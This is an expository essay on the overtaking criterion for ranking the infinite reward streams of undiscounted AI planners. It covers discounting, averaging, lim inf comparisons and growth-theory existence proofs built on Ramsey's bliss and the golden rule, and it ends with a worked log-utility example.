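# The overtaking criterion as an objective for an AI planner whose undiscounted reward is unbounded

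## Why an undiscounted planner has no total to maximise

The overtaking criterion is a rule for ranking plans that never end. Economists developed it in the 1960s to study how much a nation should save if it gives people in the distant future the same weight as people alive now. Total well-being over an endless future is infinite under many saving policies, even though some are plainly better than others, so the total can't be used to choose between them. The criterion instead compares the policies' running totals at each date and ranks them by which is ahead in the long run.

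An artificial agent that runs indefinitely and values late rewards as much as early ones faces the same difficulty. In *Treating the Future Equally*, Cai and Nitta argue that, in a model of economic growth, one can find a plan that is optimal under the overtaking criterion by solving the problem for a fixed number of steps and taking the limit as that number grows, provided two conditions hold. Both the criterion and this limiting method work in some settings and fail in others.

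### The planner and its running totals

The usual model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the planner observes the current state and chooses an action. The state and action determine a numerical reward and the probability of each possible next state. A plan is a rule for choosing an action at every step, usually called a policy when it depends on the state. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2020) compares plans by the reward streams they produce, and this section does the same. A reward stream is a sequence u₁, u₂, u₃, … of rewards, or of expected rewards when chance is involved. Its running total up to step T is S_T = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T, and T is called the horizon.

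Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning*, named after the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, has a small example that will serve for most of what follows. Picture a robot at a fork with three corridors. Corridor A pays nothing for two steps and then 2 per step for ever. Corridor B pays nothing for five steps and then 10 per step. Corridor C pays nothing for six steps and then 11 per step. The only real choice is at the fork, so there are three plans, with these running totals:

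| Horizon T | Corridor A | Corridor B | Corridor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 16 | 50 | 44 |
| 16 | 28 | 110 | 110 |
| 17 | 30 | 120 | 121 |
| 100 | 196 | 950 | 1,034 |

For any fixed T, the finite-horizon optimum is the plan with the largest running total at step T. This is A at T = 5, B at T = 10, and C from T = 17 onward.

A planner that counts reward only up to a large T needs a justification for that choice of T. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, points out that an agent's lifespan may not be known in advance, since how long people let a system run often depends on how well it performs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) adds that a planner who stops counting at T must still decide what to leave behind in case the world goes on. Valuing what it leaves requires a view of the world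 after T, which amounts to counting past T. Without such a view the planner leaves nothing. In Cai and Nitta's growth model, for example, the finite problem requires capital to be exactly zero after the last period.

### What "unbounded reward" can mean

A stream of 1s has running total T and a stream of 2s has running total 2T. The second is better at every step, but both totals become infinite as T goes to infinity, and subtracting one infinity from the other is undefined. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, therefore allow no comparison between two infinite values. All three corridors also have infinite totals, and corridor C's total would still be infinite if a loss of a million were added at the entrance.

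This is the ordinary case, and the phrase "unbounded reward" is slightly misleading here because only the total grows without limit. The reward at any one step never exceeds a fixed ceiling (11, at the fork).

The problem is different when the reward per step also has no ceiling. Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024), in *Exploration Unbound*, describe a student whose teacher pays for correctly reciting the first k digits of π, pays more for larger k, and charges for mistakes. The student can always learn another digit and so raise their rate of earning. Here even a discounted sum may be infinite. If the reward doubles each step and the discount factor is 0.9, the discounted terms still grow by a factor of 1.8 per step. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, the paper that began the economic literature, ruled this case out by assuming that economic causes alone could never raise the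 rate of enjoyment above some finite level.

The total can also fail to exist even when the running totals stay bounded. The stream 1, −1, 1, −1, … has running totals 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which never converge, so the planner has no total to maximise. Pairing the terms from the start suggests a sum of 0, while setting the first term aside and pairing the rest suggests 1.

Many undiscounted planners avoid this problem, which arises in tasks with no natural end. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that incurs a cost at each step until it reaches a goal, where a special termination action freezes the state at no further cost. The horizon is formally infinite, but the total cost is finite whenever the robot can reach the goal. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks make a similar observation in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*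 (2011). If the planner can collect the goal reward at most once and every action has a cost, total reward has an upper limit and the planner can often maximise it directly.

### Discounting, averaging and comparing running totals

The most common remedy is discounting, which multiplies the reward at step t by γ^(t−1), where the discount factor γ is a number below 1; "undiscounted" means γ = 1. If no reward exceeds r in size, the discounted sum cannot exceed r/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the stream of 1s is worth 10 and the stream of 2s is worth 20, so the planner prefers the 2s. The alternating stream also gets a value, 1/(1 + γ). The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists both this effect and a second one, that distant outcomes lose influence. How much they lose depends on γ. At the fork with γ = 0.9, corridors A, B and C are worth 16.2,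 59.0 and 58.5, so the robot takes B, although C is ahead at every horizon beyond 16. It takes A if γ is below about 0.58 and C only if γ is above 10/11. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) gives the planning timescale as roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and Hutter estimates that an agent with γ = 0.95 plans no further than 10 to 20 steps ahead. Raising γ extends this limit but does not remove it, since for any fixed horizon some task needs a longer one.

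Averaging drops the discount factor and ranks plans by the limit of S_T/T, the long-run reward per step. It ranks the stream of 2s above the stream of 1s, and corridor C highest, with an average of 11. But a finite gain or loss has no effect on the ranking, because its contribution to the average shrinks to zero as T grows. Corridor C has the same average with or without a bonus of 1,000 at the entrance, so a planner that maximises only the average has no reason to pick up the bonus. The criterion is also useless by itself in tasks that end. Dewanto and Gallagher note that if every policy finishes in a terminal state where the reward is zero for ever, every policy has an average of zero, regardless of the reward it collected earlier.

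The remaining approach, which is the idea behind overtaking, compares the plans' undiscounted running totals with each other instead of comparing their infinite sums. C passes B at step 17 and gains another point on it at every step after that, so C is the better plan. The bonus of 1,000 now counts, because the plan that collects it is 1,000 ahead at every horizon. A finite loss still cannot outweigh a higher average, so corridor C with its million-point entrance charge would still overtake B after about a million steps. The criterion is used in engineering today. *Stability and performance of stochastic economic MPC* (2025) adopts it for a control method that repeatedly solves short-horizon problems, because the cost over an infinite horizon is generally not finite, even where every finite-horizon cost is.

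### Whether to discount

If discounting makes the sums finite, a planner needs a reason not to discount. The oldest reason is moral. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of the imagination. He was following Henry Sidgwick, who held that when a person lives cannot affect the value of that person's happiness. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, trace the same view through later English economists. Arthur Pigou thought that preferring the present showed a defective "telescopic faculty", and Roy Harrod called it "a polite expression for rapacity". They also note that, at 2 per cent a year, a life that begins 35 years from now counts for half as much as an otherwise identical life that begins today.

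Ramsey's view of discounting may have been less settled than his famous phrase suggests. In the second half of his paper, he works out the discounted case, using a rate at which enjoyment now counts twice as much as enjoyment a century later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) discuss an earlier after-dinner talk that seems to conflict with the 1928 remark. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao has suggested that Ramsey was expressing a personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the paper, which would remove the conflict.

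The designer of an artificial agent may avoid discounting for a plainer reason, to stop the agent neglecting late consequences. With γ = 0.95, an outcome 200 steps away has a weight of about 1 in 28,000, so the agent would accept a loss of 10,000 then in return for a gain of 1 now. Discounting can even stop an agent from doing its job. Suppose a robot incurs a penalty of 1 per step while it waits, and can end the task at once for a penalty of 12. Without discounting, the total penalty for waiting for ever is infinite, so the robot acts. With γ = 0.9, that total is only 10, so the robot waits. Georgiev and colleagues derive conditions under which discounting makes a planner miss its goal, and they object that the discount factor usually has little meaning in engineering terms. They want designers to state the true objective and optimise that.

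Sometimes, however, a discount factor describes a real chance that the rewards will stop. If everything stops with probability 1 − γ at every step, for causes outside the agent's control, then the expected undiscounted total is exactly the discounted total with factor γ, an identity that Dewanto and Gallagher set out. A planner that discounts for this reason gives late rewards full weight if they arrive and allows for the chance that they will not. Sidgwick made the same exception, and Chichilnisky and colleagues accept it as a discount for the risk of human extinction. They show that undiscounted expected welfare is then a coherent objective, given a finite expected number of people and limits on how good or bad a life can be.

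Discounting for the risk of being switched off seems to me hard to fault, but it justifies only the discount factor γ that matches the actual risk. A factor of 0.95 would be right for an agent with a 5 per cent chance of being switched off at each step, but wrong for one expected to run for years. A constant γ also cannot represent a risk that changes with the agent's own actions.

Kenneth Arrow made two other arguments, both of which he credited to Tjalling Koopmans. One is a logical argument about giving each infinite stream a single number for its value. Koopmans and Peter Diamond showed that if this number must rise whenever any generation gains, and change only slightly when the stream changes slightly, it cannot treat all generations alike. Arrow found this argument crushing, but it has less force against a method that compares streams in pairs without assigning them numbers. Such a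 method may have to leave some pairs unranked.

Arrow's other argument is that without discounting the present generation must make unreasonable sacrifices. But extreme saving depends on the shape of the reward function as well as on the discount rate, and a planner could avoid it by changing either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a simple economy with a 5 per cent return on investment. With the values in Nicholas Stern's study of climate change, which include a discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the best policy is to save 98 per cent of output. William Nordhaus's values, with a rate of 3 per cent, give 40 per cent. William Cline's values give 67 per cent with no discounting, because he assumed that extra consumption loses its value faster as people grow richer, which leaves less reason to sacrifice for wealthy descendants.

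Discounting is also convenient because it makes the standard algorithms converge. Each round of calculation multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor γ. This is a good reason to use a discount factor in a solution method, but it gives little reason to think that later rewards matter less.

### Two demands on a "well-defined" optimal plan

For a planner that does not discount, requiring a well-defined optimal plan could mean requiring that a best plan exist, or that the comparison rule distinguish it from other plans. A rule can meet one requirement without meeting the other.

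At the fork, all three corridors have an infinite total reward. Nothing can exceed infinity, so "maximise the total", read literally, makes all three optimal and doesn't help the planner choose between them. The long-run average does better, since it selects C, but it ranks C equal to C with a bonus. Jonsson calls the average criterion "unselective" for this reason.

An optimal plan may not exist, because every plan can be improved. In an example from the economist David Gale, infinitely many generations must share a cake, and each generation values each extra bite less than the one before. Any unequal division can be improved by evening it out, but the only equal division gives everyone nothing.

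It can also fail by leaving two plans unranked. This is the particular hazard of comparing running totals, which Jonsson calls "overselective". In a version of his three-state example, one action leads to the stream 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other to 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. The running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, … and 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, …. Each plan is one point ahead at every other step, forever, so neither is at least as good as the other in the overtaking sense.

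## How the overtaking criterion compares two plans

One plan's running total of reward can pass another's and later fall behind again, so "ahead in the long run" needs an exact definition. Ramsey managed without one by looking for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from bliss, his assumed ceiling on enjoyment, as the encyclopedia article *Optimal Growth* recounts.

Later authors usually credit the overtaking criterion to two papers in the same 1965 issue of the *Review of Economic Studies*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon* and one by Hiroshi Atsumi. David Gale studied optimal growth in an economy with many goods in 1967, and explained the criterion to mathematicians in *A mathematical theory of optimal economic development* (1968). William Brock used a weaker standard in *On Existence of Weakly Maximal Programs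 in von Neumann Growth Models* (1968), and derived the criterion from axioms in 1970. Jonsson uses a relaxed form of one of Brock's requirements: if, for every n from some point on, one stream is better than another when both stop at step n, then it must be at least as good when neither stops.

### The lower limit of the lead

Take two plans with reward streams u and v, and write D_T = S_T(u) − S_T(v) for the lead that u has over v at step T. A negative lead means that u is behind. Under the overtaking criterion, u is at least as good as v when

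lim inf D_T ≥ 0 as T → ∞.

The lower limit, abbreviated "lim inf", is defined using a floor for each step T. The floor is the lowest lead from step T onward, or the value the leads fall towards if they never reach it. As T increases, the floor can rise or stay level but never fall, because fewer leads remain to be considered. The lower limit is the value the floor approaches, which may be infinite. If the leads are −5, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, …, the floor is −5 at step 1 and 1 from step 2 onward, so the lower limit is 1 despite the initial −5. The upper limit, "lim sup", is defined in the same way from the highest leads, and here it is 3. Every sequence has both, and it has an ordinary limit exactly when the two are equal.

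A lower limit of zero or more therefore means that, for any positive margin, there is a step after which u is never behind by more than that margin.

Exchanging the two plans reverses the sign of every lead, so v is at least as good as u when the upper limit of D_T is zero or less. The two limits together settle what the criterion does with any pair:

| Lower limit of D_T | Upper limit of D_T | Verdict |
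|---|---|---|
| zero or more | above zero | u is better |
| zero | zero | tie |
| below zero | zero or less | v is better |
| below zero | above zero | no ranking |

The comparison is also transitive, meaning that if u is at least as good as v, and v is at least as good as a third stream w, then u is at least as good as w. The lead of u over w is the lead of u over v plus the lead of v over w. For any ε > 0, these two leads eventually stay above −ε/2, so their sum eventually stays above −ε.

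The overtaking criterion depends only on the leads, the differences between the two plans' running totals of reward. Adding the same stream of rewards to both plans leaves the leads unchanged, so a designer can put the zero point of the reward scale anywhere. Ramsey's method instead compares plans by their total shortfall from a bliss level B. A plan's shortfall up to step T is TB − S_T, where S_T is its running total, so the plan with the smaller shortfall has the larger running total. The two methods agree when total shortfalls are finite, but the overtaking criterion does not need B.

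In a Markov decision process, Jonsson counts a policy as optimal only if it passes the test from every starting state.

### Four pairs worked by hand

| Pair | u | v | Lead of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear win | 0, 3, 3, 3, … | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, … |
| Head start | 5, 0, 1, 1, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 4, 3, 3, 3, … |
| Tie in the limit | 1½, 1¼, 1⅛, … | 2, 1, 1, 1, … | −½, −¼, −⅛, … |
| Endless exchange | 3, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, … | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 1, −1, 1, −1, … |

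In the clear win, the running totals are 3(T − 1) and 2T, so the lead is T − 3 and both limits are infinite. The stream u is behind for the first two steps, level at the third, and further ahead at every step after that.

With the head start, u collects 5 at once, earns nothing for one step, and then earns the same as v. Its lead stays at 3 from then on, so u is better even though its lead doesn't keep growing.

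In the tie, stream v has a running total of T + 1 and stream u has T + 1 − 2^(−T). Stream v is ahead at every step, but its lead of 2^(−T) shrinks to zero, so the difference between the totals has limit zero whichever stream is subtracted from the other.

The running totals in the endless exchange are 3, 3, 7, 7, 11, 11, … for u and 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, … for v. The lead of u over v alternates between 1 and −1, so its lower limit is −1 and its upper limit is 1, and the criterion doesn't rank the two plans.

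A small bonus to one plan distinguishes an unranked pair from a tied one. Adding ½ to the first reward of u makes u better in the tied pair. In the endless exchange, it changes u's lead to 1½, −½, 1½, −½, …, which still changes sign forever, so the pair remains unranked. The pair becomes ranked only when the bonus reaches 1.

### One set of names

Authors define "overtaking" differently. Gale says a plan "overtakes" another if its running total is strictly larger at every step from some point on, and "catches up" if the lower limit of its lead is zero or more. Brock calls this second condition "overtaking" and uses "strictly overtaking" when the lower limit is above zero.

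Two recent papers on justice between generations, *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) and *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025), define catching up without taking a limit. They rank u at least as good as v if, from some step on, u's running total is always at least as large as v's. This usually gives the same ranking as the lower limit, but it breaks the tie in the table in favor of v, whose running total is always ahead. Catching up can also differ from overtaking, as with the streams 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The first stream's running total leads by 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so it is better under either version of catching up. It doesn't overtake the second in Gale's sense or strictly overtake it in Brock's, because the totals are level at every other step.

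For a robot, it can matter whether plans are compared by the lower limit of the difference in their running totals or by the totals themselves at every late enough step. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) compares strategies by the probability of having reached a target by step t. If arrival earns a single reward of 1, that probability is also the expected running total. Suppose one strategy is certain to arrive at step 1, while another has an even chance of arriving at each step until it does, so its probability of having arrived by step t is 1 − 2^(−t). The lower limit produces a tie, while comparing the totals favours the certain strategy. But neither version dependably makes a robot hurry. Under both, a strategy certain to arrive at step 1,000 ties with one certain to arrive at step 1, because their totals are equal from step 1,000 onward, so a designer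 who wants speed has to add a penalty for each step.

From here on, the names have the following meanings, all based on the lower and upper limits:

| Name | Condition on the lead | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| u is at least as good as v | lower limit zero or more | catches up; overtakes |
| u overtakes v | lower limit above zero | strictly overtakes |
| overtaking optimal | lower limit zero or more against every other feasible plan | optimal; catching-up optimal |
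| weakly maximal | upper limit zero or more against every other feasible plan | weakly overtaking optimal; sporadically catching-up optimal |

The last row is the exact form of "no other feasible plan overtakes it". A rival overtakes u when the lower limit of the rival's lead is above zero, or equivalently when the upper limit of u's lead is below zero. Brock also uses plain "maximal" for a stricter condition, that no other plan is at least as good, so a single tie disqualifies a plan. Definitions in this literature need checking, since *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* uses "overtaking optimal" for a strategy that no other strategy overtakes.

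### When totals exist, the larger one wins

Suppose S_T(u) and S_T(v) converge to finite totals U and V. Then the lower and upper limits of the lead both equal U − V. So u overtakes v if U is larger than V, and the two plans tie if U and V are equal.

Gale points out that the definition covers this case, which can arise when a planner discounts. When discounted rewards have finite totals, the overtaking criterion gives the usual ranking. Schochetman and Smith (2004) prove a matching result in *Optimality Criteria for Deterministic Discrete Time Infinite Horizon Optimization* for problems where every step has a cost of zero or more. If at least one plan has a finite total cost, the plans with the lowest total cost, the overtaking optimal plans and the weakly maximal plans are the same. The criterion therefore selects the same plans as minimizing total cost for the robot that incurs a cost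 until it reaches its goal.

The proof relies on the lead converging, which can happen even when the totals don't converge. In the head start example, both totals are infinite, but the lead converges to 3.

The overtaking criterion doesn't give each stream a value. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) calls it probably the simpler tool for anyone who wants only an ordering, but adds that measuring how much better one stream is, or comparing uncertain prospects, takes something more. (Using expected rewards deals with uncertainty by averaging at each step before the comparison.) No assignment of real numbers to streams can reproduce all the criterion's verdicts. For each real number r between 0 and 1, take the constant stream r, r, r, … and the same stream with a bonus of 1 at the first step. The stream with the bonus is better, so it must be assigned a higher number, which leaves a gap between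 the two assigned numbers. If s is larger than r, both streams built from s overtake both built from r, so the gaps for different values of r cannot overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, and no two gaps share one. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such assignment exists.

### A best plan stays best as the planner carries it out

Adding the same first reward c to the front of two streams u and v does not change how the criterion compares them. After one step, the new streams (c, u) and (c, v) both have total c, so the lead is zero. After T + 1 steps, the lead is (c + S_T(u)) − (c + S_T(v)) = D_T, which is the original lead after T steps. The new sequence of leads is therefore the old one with a zero in front, and it has the same lower and upper limits. Jonsson takes this property as an axiom and credits it to Koopmans; it is usually called "stationarity"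 or "independent future".

It follows that a planner following an overtaking optimal plan never has a reason to abandon it. Suppose the plan earns c at the first step and then continues with the stream v. Suppose also that v is not at least as good as some continuation w available after the first step. Then (c, v) is not at least as good as (c, w). But the planner could have followed (c, w) from the beginning, so the original plan was not overtaking optimal. Repeating the argument covers every later step.

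The argument also holds when outcomes are random, provided that the plan can depend on what has happened so far. Suppose the first step leads to state s with probability p > 0, and the plan's continuation from s fails against some rival continuation. A changed plan could follow the original except at s, where it switches to the rival. The original plan's lead over the changed plan is then p times its continuation's lead over the rival, shifted by one step. Because p is positive, a negative lower limit stays negative when multiplied by p, so the original plan would have failed at the start. The same reasoning with upper limits shows that a weakly maximal plan stays weakly maximal.

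A planner that always maximises reward over the next ten steps has no such guarantee, because its final date moves one step later with each step it takes.

### Best of all, or merely unbeaten

If a ranking covers every pair of plans, a plan that no rival beats is at least as good as every rival. With an incomplete ranking, a plan can be unbeaten merely because the ranking doesn't compare it with some rival. In the endless exchange, for example, both streams are weakly maximal but neither is overtaking optimal.

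Brock gives an example of an economy with one good and two activities. The growing activity turns one unit of capital into two and yields no utility. The consuming activity turns two units into one and yields one unit of utility. Labour limits the combined level of the two activities to 1, and the economy starts with 1½ units of capital. Running each activity at level ½ uses and produces 1½ units of capital and yields ½ unit of utility at every step.

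The planner can instead alternate between growing and consuming. At the first step, it runs the growing activity at level 1/6 and the consuming activity at level 2/3, which uses all the capital, yields 2/3, and leaves 1 unit. It then grows at full level (yield 0, capital 2), consumes at full level (yield 1, capital 1), and repeats these two steps. The utility stream is 2/3, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and its lead over the steady plan in total utility alternates between 1/6 and −1/3. Because the lead keeps changing sign, the criterion cannot rank the two plans. Brock proves that the steady plan is weakly maximal and that no plan from this starting point is overtaking optimal.

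Jonsson reports that studies of economic growth have often used the weaker standard, while operations research mostly uses the stronger one. The weaker standard is attractive because plans that meet it exist in more models, though not in all. Brock notes that Gale's cake has no weakly maximal division.

An overtaking optimal plan's total reward eventually never trails that of any given rival by more than a negligible amount, but how long this takes can depend on the rival. Suppose a plan receives a reward of 1 at every step, and its only rivals each receive 1 more at the first step and 2 less at some later step k, with one rival for every k. The plan overtakes all of them. Yet at any horizon T, every rival whose loss comes after T is still ahead, so an overtaking optimal plan may be behind some rival at every finite horizon.

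Weak maximality guarantees much less. Against each rival, a weakly maximal plan is ahead, or behind by no more than a negligible amount, at infinitely many steps, but in between it can be far behind. For example, if the only choices are a stream that pays 1 every step and a stream that pays 2 for one step, 0 for two steps, 2 for four, 0 for eight, and so on, both are weakly maximal. The second stream is 11 ahead at step 31 and 21 behind at step 63, and the swings keep growing in proportion to the time elapsed. Weak maximality therefore gives little assurance for a planner that might be switched off at an unknown step.

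A planner that treats unranked plans as equally good can also end up with a worse plan than one it turned down. Suppose it can either accept ½ now and commit to u, or accept nothing now and choose between u and v at the next step, where u = 3, 0, 4, 0, … and v = 2, 2, 2, … are the streams from the endless exchange. At the start, (½, u) and (0, v) are unranked and both are weakly maximal, so the planner can reasonably turn down the ½, intending to follow v. One step later, u and v are unranked, so it can just as reasonably switch to u. It ends up with (0, u), which is ½ behind (½, u) at every horizon, even though no available plan beat the one it chose at either step.

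A planner can avoid the loss by remembering its original plan and keeping to it. It doesn't need to do this if its plans are overtaking optimal and it switches only finitely many times, because two optimal continuations always tie, so switching between them loses no reward in the long run.

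## When a best plan exists: the growth-theory argument

The definition of the overtaking criterion does not guarantee that an overtaking optimal plan exists. In the 1960s economists found conditions under which one does. They measured every plan against the highest reward the planner can sustain for ever, an idea that grew out of Ramsey's work on saving.

### Ramsey's bliss

Ramsey imagined a community that produces goods from labour and capital. Its enjoyment is the utility of what it consumes minus the disutility of its work. More capital allows more enjoyment, which may reach a maximum because extra capital stops adding to income or leisure, or because people already have all they could want. Otherwise enjoyment keeps rising towards a limit. Ramsey called this maximum or limit "bliss".

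If enjoyment settles at any level below bliss, the total shortfall that Ramsey wanted to minimise is infinite. A community that can make the total finite should therefore do so, which means saving enough to reach or approach bliss. Ramsey showed that this is possible even when bliss requires unlimited capital. A community that saves 1/n pounds in year n accumulates an unlimited amount, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … is infinite, while its yearly sacrifice shrinks to nothing. (Approaching bliss is necessary but not always sufficient, since shortfalls of 1, ½, ⅓, … also have an infinite total.)

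How fast should the community save? Ramsey gives a short argument that he owed to John Maynard Keynes. Suppose the community is saving z pounds a year and spends one pound more. It gains the marginal utility of a pound, but its whole approach to bliss now runs 1/z of a year late. The delay costs it 1/z of a year at the difference between bliss and present enjoyment. On the best plan the gain equals the cost, so

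saving × marginal utility of consumption = bliss − present enjoyment.

In Ramsey's illustration, a family's utility is 3 when it spends £200 a year, and bliss is 8. The marginal utility of a pound at £200 is about 1/60. A family with an income of £500 should save £300, because 300/60 = 5, which is the gap between bliss and its utility at £200. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. The rule does not depend on the rate of interest unless that rate is zero, because the production technology matters only through the level of bliss.

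### From bliss to the golden rule

Total shortfall is easiest to handle when no plan can ever exceed bliss. Every step's shortfall is then zero or more, so the total either converges or grows to infinity. But in many models a planner can exceed the best sustainable reward for a while by consuming its capital. Its shortfall is then negative at first and positive later, and the total may neither converge nor grow to infinity.

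Gale and Brock dealt with this by putting a price on capital and replacing bliss with the golden rule, which is the steady state with the highest reward that the planner can sustain for ever. The golden rule was already familiar. In the 1965 proceedings *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans credits six economists, including Edmund Phelps, Joan Robinson and von Weizsäcker, with finding it independently in the preceding few years.

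Brock models an economy with several goods. At each step the planner puts stocks x into production, obtains stocks y, and receives a reward u(x, y). It can't put in more of any good than it obtained at the previous step. The golden rule is the pair (x̄, ȳ) with the highest reward, ū, among the pairs the planner can repeat at every step, which are those where y is at least as large as x in every good.

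Brock's model has limited stocks and diminishing or constant returns. Any mixture of two feasible choices is also feasible, and its reward is at least the corresponding average of their rewards, which means the reward is concave. Brock also assumes that a small change in stocks cannot cause a disproportionately large change in reward, that some choice produces more of every good than it uses, that the planner may do nothing, and that it can eventually produce some of every good from its starting stocks.

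### A price for capital

With one good, draw a curve that shows the highest reward available in a single step for each amount that the planner adds to its capital. Adding more leaves less to consume, so the curve slopes downward. At zero on the horizontal axis its height is ū, the golden rule reward. Diminishing returns make the curve concave, so a straight line can touch it at zero and lie on or above it everywhere else. If the line's slope is −p, then for every feasible choice

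u(x, y) + p·(y − x) ≤ ū.

The number p is the supporting price of capital. If a planner adds p to its reward for each unit of capital it gains and subtracts p for each unit it loses, it can't do better in one step than the golden rule. With several goods, each has its own price, and p·(y − x) is the total value of the change in stocks.

The value loss of a step is the amount by which its price-adjusted reward falls below ū, plus the value of any stock the planner leaves unused. This loss is never negative. A step that consumes capital may have a reward above ū, but the price adjustment for the lost capital subtracts at least as much as the excess.

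Write k_0 for the starting stocks, k_t for the stocks that step t leaves, and L_T for the total value loss up to step T. When the price-adjusted rewards are added up, the changes in stocks cancel except at the two ends, so

S_T − Tū = p·(k_0 − k_T) − L_T.

A plan can therefore get ahead of the golden rule's running total only by ending up with less capital than it started with. The stocks limit how far ahead it can get, and the total loss L_T never decreases.

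### Why a best plan remains

Since stocks are bounded, so is the term p·(k_0 − k_T). If a plan's total loss is finite, its running total therefore stays within a fixed distance of Tū. Gale called such plans "good". Every other plan has infinite total loss, and its running total falls behind Tū without limit.

At least one good plan exists. Once the planner has some of every good, it can close a fixed share of the gap between its current choice and the golden rule at each step. It can do this because mixtures of feasible choices are feasible, and the reward then approaches ū at a geometric rate. The differences between the reward and ū therefore have a finite sum. Gale's 1967 proof of this point contained a small error. Gale (1971) fixed it in *Correction to "On Optimal Development in a Multi-Sector Economy"* by taking absolute values before comparing the terms with a geometric series.

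A good plan's lead over any plan with infinite loss eventually grows past any bound, so the planner can discard all plans with infinite loss. Among the good plans, one has the smallest total loss. To find it, Brock takes a sequence of plans whose total losses approach the lowest possible total, and picks out a subsequence in which the choices at step 1 converge, then a further subsequence in which the choices at step 2 converge, and so on. The limits form a feasible plan. Its loss over any fixed number of steps is at most the lowest possible total, so its loss over all steps is too.

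Now compare this least-loss plan with a good rival whose stocks are k′_t and whose total loss is L′_T. The starting stocks are the same, so the lead of the least-loss plan is

p·(k′_T − k_T) + (L′_T − L_T).

The rival's total loss minus the least-loss plan's converges to zero or more. The only other term is the difference in the value of the two plans' stocks, which vanishes if both plans' stocks approach the golden rule. In that case the least-loss plan is at least as good as the rival and is therefore overtaking optimal.

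A good plan's total loss is finite, so its loss per step must shrink to zero. If the golden rule is the only choice with no loss, the plan's stocks must approach it. The golden rule is the only such choice when u is strictly concave there, meaning that mixing the golden rule with any other choice gives strictly more reward than the average of the two. Gale's existence theorem assumes this strict concavity, and Brock recovers the theorem with the argument above.

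### An example in full

In an economy with one good, the planner starts each step with capital k, produces k^a with a = 1/3, consumes c, and keeps the rest as capital for the next step. Its reward is ln c.

Holding capital constant at k leaves k^a − k to consume. This is largest where one more unit of capital yields exactly one more unit of output. The golden rule levels are therefore capital k̄ = a^(1/(1−a)) ≈ 0.192, output of about 0.577 and consumption c̄ of about 0.385. Since ln 0.385 is about −0.95, every plan's total reward in this model is minus infinity.

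The candidate for the best plan is to save the share a of output at every step, so that k_t = a·k_(t−1)^a and c_t = (1 − a)·k_(t−1)^a. Under this plan, the logarithm of capital moves two thirds of the way to its golden rule value at each step. If the planner starts with one eighth of the golden rule capital, it goes through the following steps.

| Step | Capital at start | Output | Consumption | Reward below golden rule |
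|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.289 | 0.192 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.096 | 0.458 | 0.305 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.153 | 0.535 | 0.356 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 0.563 | 0.375 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.188 | 0.572 | 0.382 | 0.009 |

Each shortfall is a third of the one before, so the total is 0.693 × 1.5 ≈ 1.04. From any starting capital k_0 > 0, the plan's running total minus the golden rule's converges to (a/(1 − a))·ln(k_0/k̄).

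To prove the plan overtaking optimal, we compare it with any rival that has the same starting capital, writing c′_t and k′_t for the rival's consumption and capital. A rival that consumes nothing at some step gets a reward of minus infinity, so we can rule it out and assume c′_t is always positive. We set the price of the good at step t to p_t = 1/c_t, the extra reward per unit from a small increase in the plan's consumption at that step. These prices change from step to step, unlike the constant price in the general argument.

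A logarithm lies on or below its tangent, so the rival's gain in reward at step t satisfies

ln c′_t − ln c_t ≤ p_t·(c′_t − c_t).

The difference in consumption equals the difference in output minus the difference in capital kept. Output k^a also lies on or below its tangent, so the difference in output is at most a·k_(t−1)^(a−1)·(k′_(t−1) − k_(t−1)). The plan's saving rule gives

p_t·a·k_(t−1)^(a−1) = a/((1 − a)·k_(t−1)) = p_(t−1),

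where the last equality uses k_(t−1) = a·k_(t−2)^a and applies from step 2 onward. (At step 1 both plans have the same capital, so their outputs are equal.) An extra unit of capital is therefore worth the same whether the planner eats it now or invests it and eats the proceeds one step later. Putting these together, the rival's gain at step t is at most

p_(t−1)·(k′_(t−1) − k_(t−1)) − p_t·(k′_t − k_t).

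Adding these bounds from step 1 to step T cancels every term except the first, which is zero, and the last, so the rival's total lead is at most p_T·(k_T − k′_T). The rival's capital can't be negative, so the lead never exceeds p_T·k_T = k_T/c_T. The plan saves the share a and consumes the share 1 − a, so this ratio is a/(1 − a) = 0.5 at every step.

So no rival is ever ahead by more than 0.5. A rival can come fairly close to that by following the plan and then eating all its output at some step. This puts it ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 ahead but leaves it nothing to produce with afterward.

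The overtaking criterion requires the limit superior of the rival's lead to be zero or less, so a bounded lead isn't enough.

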